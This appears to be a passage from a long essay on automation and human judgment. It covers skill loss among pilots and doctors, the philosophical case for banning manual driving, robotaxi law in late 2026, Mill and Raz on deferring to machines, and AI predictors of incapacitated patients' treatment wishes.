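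The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). People who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked, but weaker solvers may have asked more often. Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly steer learners towards one way of using the same tool, for instance by withholding answers or making learners take notes. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and in four, steering learners to do more of the thinking raised their later test scores.

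The number of experts eventually depends on how well beginners learn. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps people learn much from a machine's draft only if they already know the work. If a firm gives routine drafting to machines, its senior lawyers may stay as skilled as ever for years, so the firm may not notice a problem until they retire and nobody has learned to replace them.

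### Aviation's remedy

Aviation regulators have long assumed that pilots lose skill without practice. American rules let a private pilot go almost two years without flying and still take off alone in good weather, but a pilot who relies on instruments must have practised within the past six months. These limits guard against pilots not flying at all, but an airline pilot who flies every week with the autopilot on can easily meet them.

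Newer measures deal with automation directly. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let their pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Since 2019 it has also required airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including slow flight and flight with unreliable airspeed readings.

Airlines pay for the simulators, the instructors and the time pilots spend training instead of carrying passengers. Practising on ordinary flights avoids most of this expense but reduces the safety margin. When the 747 pilots abandoned a landing and climbed away by hand with the flight director on, they missed their assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 cases. So it makes sense to practise when pilots have little else to do. But steering by hand at those times mostly exercises the skill that pilots retain best, and Casner and colleagues doubt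 that following the flight director does much to maintain their skill at reading the instruments.

The evidence that practice works is limited. In the simulator, pilots who reported more recent practice at hand-flying did not do significantly better at it. The seven who said they at least sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in training handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may have pilots rehearse a few familiar faults, which doesn't prepare them for an unfamiliar one. The study had only 16 pilots and relied on their own reports of practice, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. A convincing test would randomly assign pilots to different kinds of practice and, months later, surprise them with a fault they hadn't rehearsed.

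If the fall in the Polish clinics was real, it also suggests that regularly working without AI isn't enough to preserve skill, since those doctors did so on many days and still declined. Doctors may also need feedback, such as being told afterwards which growths they missed.

### Skills that nobody misses

Most people can no longer do long division quickly or navigate by the stars, and they manage well without these skills. Forbidding calculators to preserve long division would be odd. Maintaining an old skill also takes time from learning a new one, so someone who wants to preserve a skill should have to explain what it is for.

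This is a good objection to preserving every skill, and it applies to some of those in the studies above. None of the 747 pilots practised navigating by radio beacon, and if an aircraft has several independent navigation computers, letting that skill go may be sensible. But mental arithmetic is unusually easy to give up. Calculators almost never give a wrong answer to the sum someone typed in, and if one fails, another is always within reach and few people need the answer within seconds. A person who can no longer do long division can also still notice that a restaurant bill of £4,000 is absurd.

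An airline pilot needs to be able to recognise a false speed reading when the automation has failed and she has no time to relearn the skill. Without it, she may not notice that anything is wrong.

Fan gives another reason to doubt the comparison with calculators. Earlier machines mostly took over simpler mental work, and schools responded by teaching the harder work that machines couldn't do. Students now hand over much of that harder work too. In about 575,000 student conversations with Anthropic's AI, Claude, the tasks students delegated most were creating and analysing. These conversations don't measure what skills students have lost, and Fan says nobody has yet measured the effect on a whole population. But moving people on to work that machines can't do is only possible if such work exists and people still learn enough to do it.

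Some people would keep a skill even if they never needed it, because they value exercising it. For those who care only about results, losing the skill may be acceptable if, after years of use, people and the machine together do better than practised people did before it arrived, even counting the days when the machine fails. In the Polish clinics, AI had not yet made up for any skill the doctors had lost, because they did no better with it than they had done without it a few months earlier.

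## Should manual driving be outlawed?

People who keep driving to maintain their skill, or because they enjoy it, put others at risk. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, the philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017) think people should not be allowed to drive if a driverless car would put others at less risk. This takes the performance argument further than its usual conclusion, because they want the law to stop people from making driving decisions at all.

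### From safer cars to a ban

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People arguably have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to put others at risk without consent.
2. The public accepts the danger of driving only as far as it is necessary for the transport and convenience that cars provide.
3. A driverless car that is safer for third parties provides the same transport and convenience with less danger.
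4. Anyone who then takes the wheel endangers others unnecessarily, like a drunk driver.
5. The law should therefore prohibit manual driving.

Sparrow and Howard defend premise 2 by citing the popularity of drunk-driving laws and the growing support for limits on passive smoking. They also apply the same standard to driverless cars, which they say it is unethical to sell until they are safer than human drivers.

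In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey state the principle behind premise 4. If two means to an end are equally available, about equally effective and about equally costly, a person must not choose the one that imposes a significantly higher risk of death or injury on others. On this principle, driving manually becomes wrong once driverless cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, work as well and endanger other people significantly less. We already demand more of people who have been drinking, who must find another way home even when it is inconvenient.

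A moral duty to use a driverless car does not by itself establish a legal one, and *A duty to use autonomous vehicles* also separates the two. To justify a law, Bhargava and Berkey compare manual driving with refusing a vaccine. Each person who switches to a driverless car protects others, and the protection per person grows as more people switch, because driverless cars can coordinate with one another. They cite projections that such cars would save 1,100 American lives a year at 10% adoption, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. That is 110 lives per percentage point up to 10%, and about 300 per point between 50% and 90%. These projections depend on what the forecasters assumed about safety at each level of adoption, so they illustrate the effect but don't prove it. Bhargava and Berkey also defend a narrower ban than Sparrow and Howard do, one that would begin with the production and sale of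 new manual cars for public roads.

### Lawsuits as a route to a ban

Sparrow and Howard expect the courts to put pressure on legislators. Suppose a driver switches off her car's self-driving system and badly injures a cyclist. The cyclist could sue her for negligence, arguing that it was careless to take the wheel. He would have to show that the system was much less likely to crash than she was, either in general or in that situation. The detailed data that driverless fleets collect would help him.

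She might reply that most people still drive themselves, but courts don't always accept common practice as a defence. In a 1932 American case about the tugboat *T. J. Hooper*, an appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because his tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few other owners supplied them.

Because negligence suits of this kind threaten people whose cars can drive themselves, they would give anyone who enjoys driving a reason to buy a car that can't. Product liability could counter that incentive. An injured person or a government could sue a manufacturer for selling cars with no self-driving system or with an optional manual mode. Under the risk-utility test that many American courts apply, a product's design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits compared with a safer alternative. Sparrow and Howard think manual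 control will eventually fail that test.

Successful lawsuits would make manual driving more expensive but wouldn't ban it. A driver who loses pays damages, usually through her insurer, and can keep driving. A manufacturer can raise its prices to cover the claims. Legislators would still have to decide whether to forbid manual driving.

### How much risk a driver adds

At the American rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, driving 10,000 miles a year carries about a 1 in 8,400 chance each year of a death, whether the driver's or someone else's. If a machine would remove 80% of that risk, choosing to drive would add about a 1 in 10,500 chance of a death each year. The 80% is an assumption, because even Waymo's record is too short to show such a reduction in deaths.

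Some of this risk is to the driver herself, and premise 1 allows her to take it. If we also assume that half of those who die are other people, she adds about 1 in 21,000 to the risk that others face. A sober, careful driver adds less than this average.

Driving manually instead of letting a machine drive raises the chance that someone will die on a ten-mile trip by about 1 in 10 million. Over the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year, that adds up to more than 28,000 deaths. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether to judge manual driving by the risk of a single trip or by the total number of deaths.

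In *Self-driving Cars and the Right to Drive*, Ratoff (2022) judges manual driving one trip at a time. He starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, and he counts something as harm only if it violates somebody's rights. He argues that people have a right only against significant risks, not every needless one, since jogging outside instead of on a treadmill at home violates nobody's rights even though the jogger might knock someone over. A woman who goes for a drive instead of watching television adds the whole risk of a drive, while a woman who drives to work instead of taking a driverless car adds only the difference in risk between the two cars. So if the leisure drive violates nobody's rights, driving to work doesn't either.

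The comparison is correct, but one can also run the argument backwards. Bhargava and Berkey accept that driving on public roads purely for pleasure is often wrong already. Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, reject the idea that traffic risks are too small to matter. They use a thought experiment about a hand grenade to argue that the risks are not negligible, and that people don't accept such risks without some compensation. Today a driver's compensation is that she may expose others to about the same risk as they impose on her. If most people switch to safer cars, those who still drive will impose more risk than they bear in return. (Pedestrians who never drive get a poor bargain even now.)

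A law also applies to every trip. Legislators therefore have reason to consider the 28,000 deaths even if no single driver wrongs anyone, unless they share Ratoff's view that only rights violations can justify coercion.

The same numbers help test the comparison with drunk driving. Suppose that drinking up to the usual American legal limit makes a driver four times as dangerous, which is in line with common estimates for crashes. A sober person would be five times as dangerous as the assumed machine, so the comparison is fair in relative terms. But the drunk driver adds about 3.6 deaths per 100 million miles to a sober driver's 1.19, while the sober driver adds about 0.95 to the machine's 0.24. Drunk driving therefore adds nearly four times as much danger per mile in absolute terms, which supports Ratoff's claim that the state may forbid it and still allow sober driving. Bhargava and Berkey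 reply that the size of the risk isn't all that matters, because even a 5% or 10% increase in the danger to others is hard to excuse if the safer choice burdens a person very little.

### Testing the premises

Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that speed limiters would also save many lives, yet the public hasn't demanded them. They argue that drivers see a limiter as a restriction on their cars but will see self-driving as an improvement, so the public will have less sympathy for anyone who refuses it. This prediction may be right, but premise 2 is still doubtful, because people evidently accept a lot of unnecessary danger.

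A speed limiter set to the legal maximum only stops drivers from breaking the law, so anyone who would ban driving to prevent avoidable deaths ought to want limiters first. Since July 2024, the European Union has required every new car sold there to have a system that warns or slows a speeding driver, but the driver can override it or switch it off. Long stretches of the German Autobahn have no general speed limit, although Müller and Gogoll point out that drivers there must still drive slowly enough to control the car.

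Defenders of a ban can say that people are wrong to tolerate so much danger. Bhargava and Berkey make a similar point about driving a Hummer among pedestrians when a smaller car would do just as well. This position is consistent, but defenders who take it can no longer claim that a ban follows from standards the public already holds.

Careful drivers have a different complaint, that a ban could put them at more risk for the benefit of others. Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that a small minority of young or reckless drivers cause most deaths, so a machine could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. They expect engineers to close the gap between the average driver and the best one quickly. If that doesn't happen, they argue, governments should still base the decision on total deaths, because waiting would risk many lives to spare a few. The UK's Automated Vehicles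 Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

A law that instead exempted careful drivers would require officials to identify them, and driving records are poor evidence. At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year has a crash worth reporting to the police about once in 25 years. About 67% of average drivers would therefore have a clean record over ten years, compared with 87% of drivers who are three times as safe. A device that recorded speed and braking would reveal more, but it would reduce drivers' privacy.

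The argument also depends on how much of a burden switching to a driverless car would be for each person. Bhargava and Berkey would not ban driving as soon as such cars go on sale, since many people couldn't afford one and need their old cars to get to work. They use the same reasoning to explain why it is acceptable to drive today instead of taking a safer bus, because the bus is slower, more crowded and tied to a timetable. Cars also last a long time. Sparrow and Howard cite average ages of 9.8 years in the EU and 11.4 in the United States, and they expect a realistic law to apply only to new cars, or to ban manual driving only in cars that can drive themselves.

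Sparrow and Howard expect driverless cars to help people who are too old, too young or too disabled to drive. That is a good reason to allow the cars, but it is a reason to ban manual driving only if the service would otherwise be too expensive or too scarce to reach these people.

Drivers on many rural roads have no driverless car to switch to. Sparrow and Howard's argument depends on cars that can handle all ordinary roads, and Bhargava and Berkey's depends on SAE Level 5, but Waymo's taxis serve only parts of certain cities. Because a machine's performance has to be proven separately in each operating domain, a ban would also have to be justified separately in each. The best candidate would be a city centre where driverless cars run in all weathers and everyone can get one. Such a ban would not cover rural roads, where roughly two-fifths of American road deaths happen.

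A driverless car also has to know where its passenger is going, so the company that runs it can record the trip and could refuse to make it. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, warns in *How self driving cars threaten autonomy* that the promise of smoother traffic could become a pretext for stopping people from driving when and where they want. It cites a study in which congestion fell only when every vehicle was autonomous. Bhargava and Berkey see the same pressure towards an all-driverless road, but they welcome it and use similar findings to argue for a ban.

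Phones and many new cars already record where people go. Legislators could limit what data companies keep and forbid them to refuse a trip without a court order. But such rules protect passengers only as long as governments keep them in force, and a person with a manual car depends on them less. A general ban would also make it hard for people to take driving back from machines, because after some years few would own a car they could drive or know how to drive one.

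Losing the ability to drive manually would matter most in an emergency. In December 2025 a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights and left several Waymo cars stuck in the road, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. If every car in a city had the same fault during a wildfire, people might be unable to leave. A country that banned manual driving would need to keep in reserve some vehicles that people can drive, and some people who are in practice at driving them.

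Finally, many people love to drive. In *Why We Drive*, discussed in Mind Matters (2020), the philosopher and mechanic Matthew Crawford defends driving as a form of freedom. *Driving Into the Future* lists the satisfaction of controlling one's own destiny on the open road among the benefits to weigh against pollution and other harms. Bhargava and Berkey answer that nobody would accept "staying sober would have spoiled my evening" as an excuse for drunk driving. A drinker can drink when she isn't going to drive, and people who love driving can do it on racetracks and private roads. *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?* reaches a similar conclusion after failing to derive a right to drive from freedom of movement.

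Allowing manual driving on racetracks is a good reply to people who drive for pleasure. It is a weaker reply to someone who values driving as part of running her own life, since a racetrack doesn't take her anywhere. But she would still choose her destination in a driverless car, and it is hard to see why doing the steering as well should matter enough to outweigh a stranger's safety.

Müller and Gogoll would ban manually driven cars from regular traffic, but they end by proposing a way to reconcile the ban with people's fondness for driving. They leave aside whether a person should always be able to take control in an emergency. Engineers could also preserve some of the pleasure of driving on public roads by building a car that lets a person steer until she is about to hit something and then takes over, much as Auto GCAS does in a fighter jet. Such a car would intervene so late that it might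 let her drive too fast past a school, and it would probably prevent fewer injuries than one that did all the driving.

### Measures short of a ban

Milder measures could reduce the danger from human drivers, which would leave fewer deaths for a ban to prevent.

Prices may move some people away from manual driving without any new law. Sparrow and Howard expect insurers to charge less to people who give up the option of driving, and rental companies to prefer cars without steering wheels. But premiums reflect what insurers expect to pay out, which can be far less than the harm. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that value, the extra 1 in 10,500 risk of a death comes to about $1,200 a year, or $600 if half the risk falls on the driver herself. A tax of that size, with something added for injuries, would charge her for the danger and leave her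 free to drive. Rich drivers could easily pay it and carry on driving, though, which would leave the people around them no safer. Bhargava and Berkey also suggest tax credits for driverless cars and a programme to buy back manual ones, to speed up the change while driverless cars remain more expensive.

Stricter licensing and devices in the car could target the most dangerous driving. In 2016, crashes involving drunk drivers killed 10,497 people in the United States, 28% of all road deaths. If the share is still similar and every car had a lock that reliably kept drunk people from driving, deaths per 100 million miles would fall from 1.19 to about 0.86. The assumed machine's advantage would shrink by about a third. No lock would work that well, and some of those crashes would have happened anyway, so the effect would be smaller. Mandatory speed limiters would shrink the advantage further.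 Frequent driving tests would catch people whose eyesight or reactions had declined, but would do less about people who drive well only when an examiner is watching.

Governments could also reserve some roads for driverless cars and leave the rest open to everyone, which would supply evidence that the case for a ban now lacks. Sparrow and Howard believe driverless cars would be much safer without human drivers around them, because human drivers are hard to predict and may learn to cut in front of cars that always give way. But they concede it would be difficult to establish what such roads would be like. A city could find out by closing one district to manual cars for a few years and comparing injuries there with those in similar districts nearby. The trial would also show whether pedestrians start stepping out in front of cars they know will stop. Sparrow and Howard regard this as a harder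 problem because removing human drivers doesn't solve it.

### Laws that keep a person at the wheel

Although philosophers discuss banning human drivers, two New York state legislators have introduced a bill to ban robotaxis outright. The state allows companies to test self-driving cars only with a human driver monitoring them. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting cities outside New York City, such as Buffalo and Albany, opt into driverless pilots for which each company would pay $1 million, but she withdrew the plan in February 2026. Streetsblog Empire State's *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* attributes the plan's defeat to an alliance of labour unions, safety advocates and a drivers' group backed by Uber. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes Waymo's absence from the city to the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions. Sayers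 (2026), in *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now*, did not expect the service to arrive for some time.

Uber and Waymo have spent more than $15 million on lobbying in the state in 2026, though mostly on other matters. Of that, $12.7 million came from an Uber-backed group campaigning on insurance (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). Waymo itself spent about $1.1 million in the first half of the year, according to Streetsblog Empire State.

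The unions' main concern is jobs, while the safety argument against delay is that it would mean more injuries. If a full-time driver covers 30,000 miles a year, replacing about 28 drivers would prevent one injury crash a year at the rates in the IIHS study. Using Waymo's own figures, the number is about 11. Both are rough estimates based on data from other cities and for human drivers in general, and professional drivers in New York may be safer than average.

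Losing a job is a serious harm, but needing a wage gives drivers no reason to want to make the driving decisions themselves. A city could tax driverless rides to support drivers who lose their income, or limit the number of robotaxis so that the change happens mostly as drivers retire. No comparable policy can restore a leg lost in a crash. If driverless cars prove as safe in New York as elsewhere, the jobs argument justifies helping drivers and perhaps slowing the transition, but not keeping people at the wheel indefinitely.

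A law could preserve driving jobs by requiring a person to sit in the vehicle and watch it. California's legislature twice passed bills to require a trained person in self-driving heavy trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. Bainbridge called this kind of job impossible. Sparrow and Howard cite estimates that someone who has stopped paying attention needs at least two seconds, and possibly more than 30, to understand what is happening on the road.

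People can help a driverless car more reliably once it has stopped than by supervising it as it drives, which requires them to stay alert for hours in case it makes a mistake. A Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting, and in July 2026 federal regulators asked operators to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews. California's Senate Bill 1246, which Newsom has signed, requires companies to provide local technicians who can help at the scene, and to use remote drivers who are in the United States and hold American licences. Cities and counties will be able to penalise a company whose car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

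### The law in late 2026

None of the jurisdictions below forbids people to drive. Their laws differ over whether a car may carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

| Place | Driverless passenger service | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| California | Legal with state permits | The new duties towards emergency crews apply from July 2028 |
| New York State | Not legal | Companies may test with a human driver monitoring the car |
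| United Kingdom | Pilot services only, until the 2024 Act takes full effect, which the government plans for 2027 | Vehicles must match careful and competent drivers |
| Germany | Legal in approved areas since 2021 | A person must supervise from a distance and be able to switch the system off |
| Japan | Legal since 2023 | Operators need a permit from the local authorities |
| China | Legal in some cities | Cities such as Shenzhen and Beijing set their own rules and issue permits |

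In the United States, federal rules mainly govern how manufacturers build cars, and the states decide who or what may drive them, so the same Waymo can be legal in California and illegal in New York.

For decades, international law favoured human drivers. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds Germany and the United Kingdom among others, required every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022, an amendment has allowed an automated system to meet that requirement if it complies with the relevant technical and national rules.

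Germany has gone furthest in discussing whether a state may require people to use automated driving systems. In 2017 the government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving concluded that a legal duty to use fully automated transport would be ethically questionable if it made people submit to the demands of technology. According to CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (2020), a former German judge has suggested that the constitution may protect a right to drive, though he added that the law on the subject had a long way to develop.

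But the commission also said that automated collision prevention may be socially and ethically required where it can reduce harm. European law already reflects this view. The EU has required automatic emergency braking in all new cars since July 2024, though people may still drive them manually.

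## The right to decide for oneself, even badly

The case for banning manual driving rests on the danger to other people. But many decisions mainly affect the person who makes them, such as what to study, whom to marry or whether to have an operation. She may have a right to make these decisions herself, even if a machine would make them better.

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of the right to decide for oneself in *On Liberty* (1859). Under his harm principle, society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not merely for her own good. If she wants to put her savings into a restaurant that is bound to fail, her friends can warn her or beg her to reconsider, but they may not force her to stop.

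Part of Mill's case is that an ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone who might interfere, so interference would usually go wrong. That was a reasonable assumption about Victorian officials, but it is less safe about a machine with access to ten years of her messages and medical records. If such a machine could predict what would be good for her better than she could, this part of Mill's case would favour letting it decide.

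Mill also had an argument that doesn't depend on who judges best. Custom, he wrote, is some evidence of what other people have learned, but their experience may be too narrow, they may have misread it, or the custom may not suit a particular person. Even if a custom is good and suits her, following it merely because it is the custom doesn't develop her perception or judgment. He compared these faculties to muscles, which people strengthen only by using them.

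A recommendation based on millions of other people's choices is a lot like a custom. Engineers can use more data to widen the experience behind it, and they can personalise it. But a user who accepts it without thinking exercises no more judgment when it is perfect than when it is bad.

### Raz's test for deferring

Mill's harm principle limits what others may force a person to do. It doesn't say when she herself has good reason to do as someone else directs. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz worked on that question for decades, and Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, gave his mature answer. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, restates its two central conditions:

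1. She would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her if she intended to be guided by the authority's directives than if she did not.
2. The matter is one where it is better to conform to those reasons than to decide for herself.

The reasons that "already apply" to a person are those she has regardless of what the authority directs, such as a pilot's reason to avoid a collision. Raz thought of these reasons as facts, so she can be mistaken about them. If both conditions hold, the directive replaces her own weighing of the reasons instead of being added to it. This can make sense, as in the case of the supervisor who checked scans. If she overrode a more accurate machine at random, she and the machine together did worse than the machine alone, so she would have done better to defer.

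Raz was writing about governments and laws, which claim a right to rule. Machines have no such right, but his conditions can still be used to test whether a person has reason to let a machine decide. He compared following an authority with taking advice or relying on a technical device.

The first condition can give different results for different people. A tourist who follows her phone's directions will probably reach her hotel sooner than by relying on her own sense of direction, but a taxi driver with thirty years' experience in the city may not. The condition can also fail when the machine is more useful as an adviser, because a person would then do better by taking its output into account than by intending to follow it.

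The second condition contains an exception that lets people decide for themselves, even badly. Hardly anyone would insist on deciding for themselves when to brake for a child, but most people would want to choose their own spouse even if a matching program had a better record. Between these extremes, the exception is a matter of degree, because Raz thought other reasons could outweigh the value of deciding for oneself. Someone who enjoys picking shares might sensibly do it with £500 and leave her pension in an index fund.

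Deciding for oneself might sometimes matter more than deciding well, perhaps because some questions have no correct answer apart from the person's own values. Choosing might also be part of what makes a person's life her own, or she might lose the ability to judge if she always deferred.

### Predicting what a patient would want

Even when the right answer depends on a person's values, a machine might answer better than she can, because her values are facts about her that it might learn. Medicine is a good place to test this, because doctors often treat patients who can no longer communicate and have left no instructions. In many countries a relative is then supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment.

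To measure how well relatives do this, researchers describe a situation, such as a coma after a stroke, and ask a patient which treatments he would want. They separately ask a relative to guess his answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* summarises 16 such studies covering 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 paired answers. Relatives were right about 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*. In studies of dementia collected by *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, the median accuracy was 71%.

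The evidence is mixed on whether relatives judge a patient's wishes more accurately after talking to him about them. The review behind the 68% figure found no significant improvement, while a 1994 study of 50 pairs found considerably higher accuracy among those who had talked.

Even these percentages may overstate how well relatives know what patients want. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and relatives considered treatments for a stroke, and the relatives' guesses matched the patients' choices 76.5% of the time. But most patients wanted the same thing, so anyone who knew the most popular option could have guessed more accurately without knowing the patient. The table compares the relatives' accuracy with that of guessing the most popular option for three of the four scenarios.

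| Choice | Relatives right | Most popular option right |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or a place in a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |

In the fourth scenario, which offered a place in a trial of a different design, the relatives did no better than chance. Across the three scenarios in the table, relatives recognised only 12 of the 67 unusual choices. Their knowledge ought to help most with the patients who made these choices, since the most popular option is wrong for all of them.

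A statistical tool could therefore match relatives fairly easily. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed one called the Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, their attitudes and the treatments they would want. A model would then estimate an incapacitated patient's preferences from the answers of people like her. Rid and Wendler thought it could predict an average person's preferences at least as accurately as relatives do.

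Critics objected that this doesn't respect the patient's autonomy. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) summarises their argument that her treatment should depend on her own values and not on correlations with her race, age or social position. If 80% of women like her refuse a ventilator, doctors can't tell from that figure why she would refuse it, or whether she is in the other 20%.

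Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, tried to meet this objection. They proposed adapting a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to the individual patient, using her own writing and choices, such as emails, social media posts and past treatment decisions. They argued that such a tool was technically feasible and ethically desirable, but they didn't measure the accuracy of a working system.

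There is still little evidence on preference predictors. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a 2024 review, found that they were not yet being used in patients' medical decisions. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests that AI may prove more reliable than relatives, but notes that research has yet to compare them.

A small experiment in Singapore gives some idea of how a personal predictor might perform. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) describes how 15 people aged 40 or over trained an AI agent to speak for them if they could no longer speak for themselves. They told it which daily activities mattered to them, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, starting with a treatable infection and ending with weeks left to live and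 a family in disagreement. In each, they decided whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons. Their feedback was added to the agent's instructions for the next scenario.

Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of the 75 cases (86.7%), but in nine of those they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading its reasons. The agent had predicted their original choice in 56 cases (75%). Agreement is therefore a poor measure of prediction when people see the machine's answer before they say whether they agree. Guessing the more popular choice in each scenario would have been right 53 times, so the personal information may have added very little. The experiment had 15 participants and used a model from 2024, so it can't show how well a better predictor would do.

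### Whether a correct prediction settles the matter

A doctor should ask a conscious, competent patient what she wants even if a machine can predict her answer with 99% accuracy. The machine will sometimes be wrong, but the main reason to ask is that predicting a patient's consent doesn't give the doctor permission to treat her, as her actual consent would. Similarly, even if I know that a friend would lend me his car, I don't have his permission to borrow it until he gives it.

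*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) makes a related distinction within substituted judgment, between the factual question of what the patient would have decided if she could and the moral claim that doctors ought to follow that decision. A better predictor can improve the answer to the factual question, but it can't establish the moral claim. Someone might instead think, for example, that doctors should do whatever is best for the patient now.

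Still, the objection is much weaker when the patient is unconscious and cannot decide. The choice is then between her relative's guess, the doctor's opinion and a machine's prediction, none of which is her own decision. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) notes that people often defend substituted judgment as respect for the patient's former autonomy, since it ties her treatment to the values she held when she could last decide. If that is the aim, accuracy matters a great deal, and a relative who is wrong a third of the time has no obvious advantage over a machine that is wrong less often.

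*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for patients unable to decide for themselves. Twenty-one supported the idea of a tool that predicts what the patient would choose, but a major theme was that relatives should decide how to use its output. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

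A deeper difficulty for prediction is that the preference may not exist yet. Nine of the 15 people in the Singapore experiment revised at least one of their stated preferences during it, and one said that small details of a scenario could shift her choice. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways. Some of them presumably work out what they want only by facing the choice. A machine could perhaps predict what someone will eventually decide, but telling her the prediction may change her decision.

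Some questions have no correct answer apart from a person's values, but this is a weaker reason to let her decide than it first seems. If her values are settled and she can't speak, a machine may eventually report them better than anyone else. There are other reasons to leave the decision with her when she can speak or hasn't made up her mind.

### Choices that make a life one's own

Raz himself explained the exception by saying that autonomous people partly create what is valuable in their lives. They give themselves new reasons by taking on projects, commitments and relationships.

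Suppose a machine correctly predicts that a student choosing between becoming a doctor and becoming a cellist would earn more and be slightly happier as a doctor. If she chooses the cello anyway, she gains reasons to practise for four hours a day, to move to a city with an orchestra and to care about Bach. None of these reasons applied to her when she asked the machine. The first half of Raz's test covers only reasons that already apply, so it can't fully settle a choice that creates new ones.

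This also explains why a choice that turns out badly can be worth protecting. If she fails as a cellist, she has still run her own life. Wheeler requires a fully autonomous agent to revise her own life-plan, and she can hardly do that if someone else corrects it whenever it looks likely to fail.

Nobody chooses everything in life, and many people are glad of things they didn't choose, such as their native language or an inherited family business. So a career chosen by a machine could also become a person's own. She might take the machine's advice, grow to love medicine and eventually commit herself to it. But that commitment would still be a decision, and she would need to be free to refuse it.

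The argument also doesn't apply to most everyday choices. Few people express who they are by choosing a phone tariff, so most lose no self-expression by letting a machine pick the cheapest one. But people differ on which choices are trivial. A keen cook may want to choose her own tomatoes, while her neighbour is happy for an app to order the groceries.

### Keeping the ability to judge

Mill's claim that judgment needs exercise is partly empirical, and research on deskilling gives it some support. Students who had AI solve their practice problems did worse later without it, and pilots who relied on a flight computer struggled to keep track of where they were. But nobody has shown that people who let machines choose their films and routes to work become worse at choosing whom to marry. The deskilling studies tested task-specific skills, and judgment about how to live may depend more on experience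 of life than on practice at small decisions.

Even if Mill is right, his argument doesn't give a person reason to make any particular decision herself. She can strengthen her muscles by training with weights and still take the lift to the tenth floor. Similarly, she could keep her judgment in good condition by making some decisions herself and still leave the rest to a machine.

The one ability she must keep, however, is telling which machines she should defer to. Raz wrote that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". If she can't form reliable beliefs about whom to follow, following someone improves her decisions only by luck. A person who has stopped making her own judgments in some field may not notice that a new version of her adviser is worse than the old one, or that it now gives advice on matters where nobody has tested it.

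### Machines that overrule people for their own good

Sometimes a machine protects a person from her own choice by overriding it or making it hard to act on. In an early example from the 1970s, American regulations led carmakers to build cars that would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Many drivers hated the device, and in 1974 Congress stopped regulators from requiring it.

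The engineers were right about seat belts, and few people care much about being free to go without one. Raz's exception therefore gives these drivers little protection, and most of them had good reason to do as the car required. Mill's principle still counts against forcing them, at least if the risk is mainly to themselves. Most American states later passed laws requiring seat belts, which Mill would presumably have opposed too. But a driver with an urgent reason can break the law and pay a fine, whereas a locked ignition keeps her from starting the car until she buckles up.

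Mill thought some interference was compatible with liberty. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is sure to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky and the man understands the risk, others may warn him and must then let him cross.

Designers can apply the same distinction. If a fraudster poses as a customer's builder, a banking app that stops the payment helps her do what she wanted, which was to pay the builder. An app that blocks a payment because she gambles too much overrules her. It could instead show her how much she has lost this month and ask her to confirm. If the app could predict her regret very accurately, it could give her a better warning, but under Mill's principle it would still have to let her pay.

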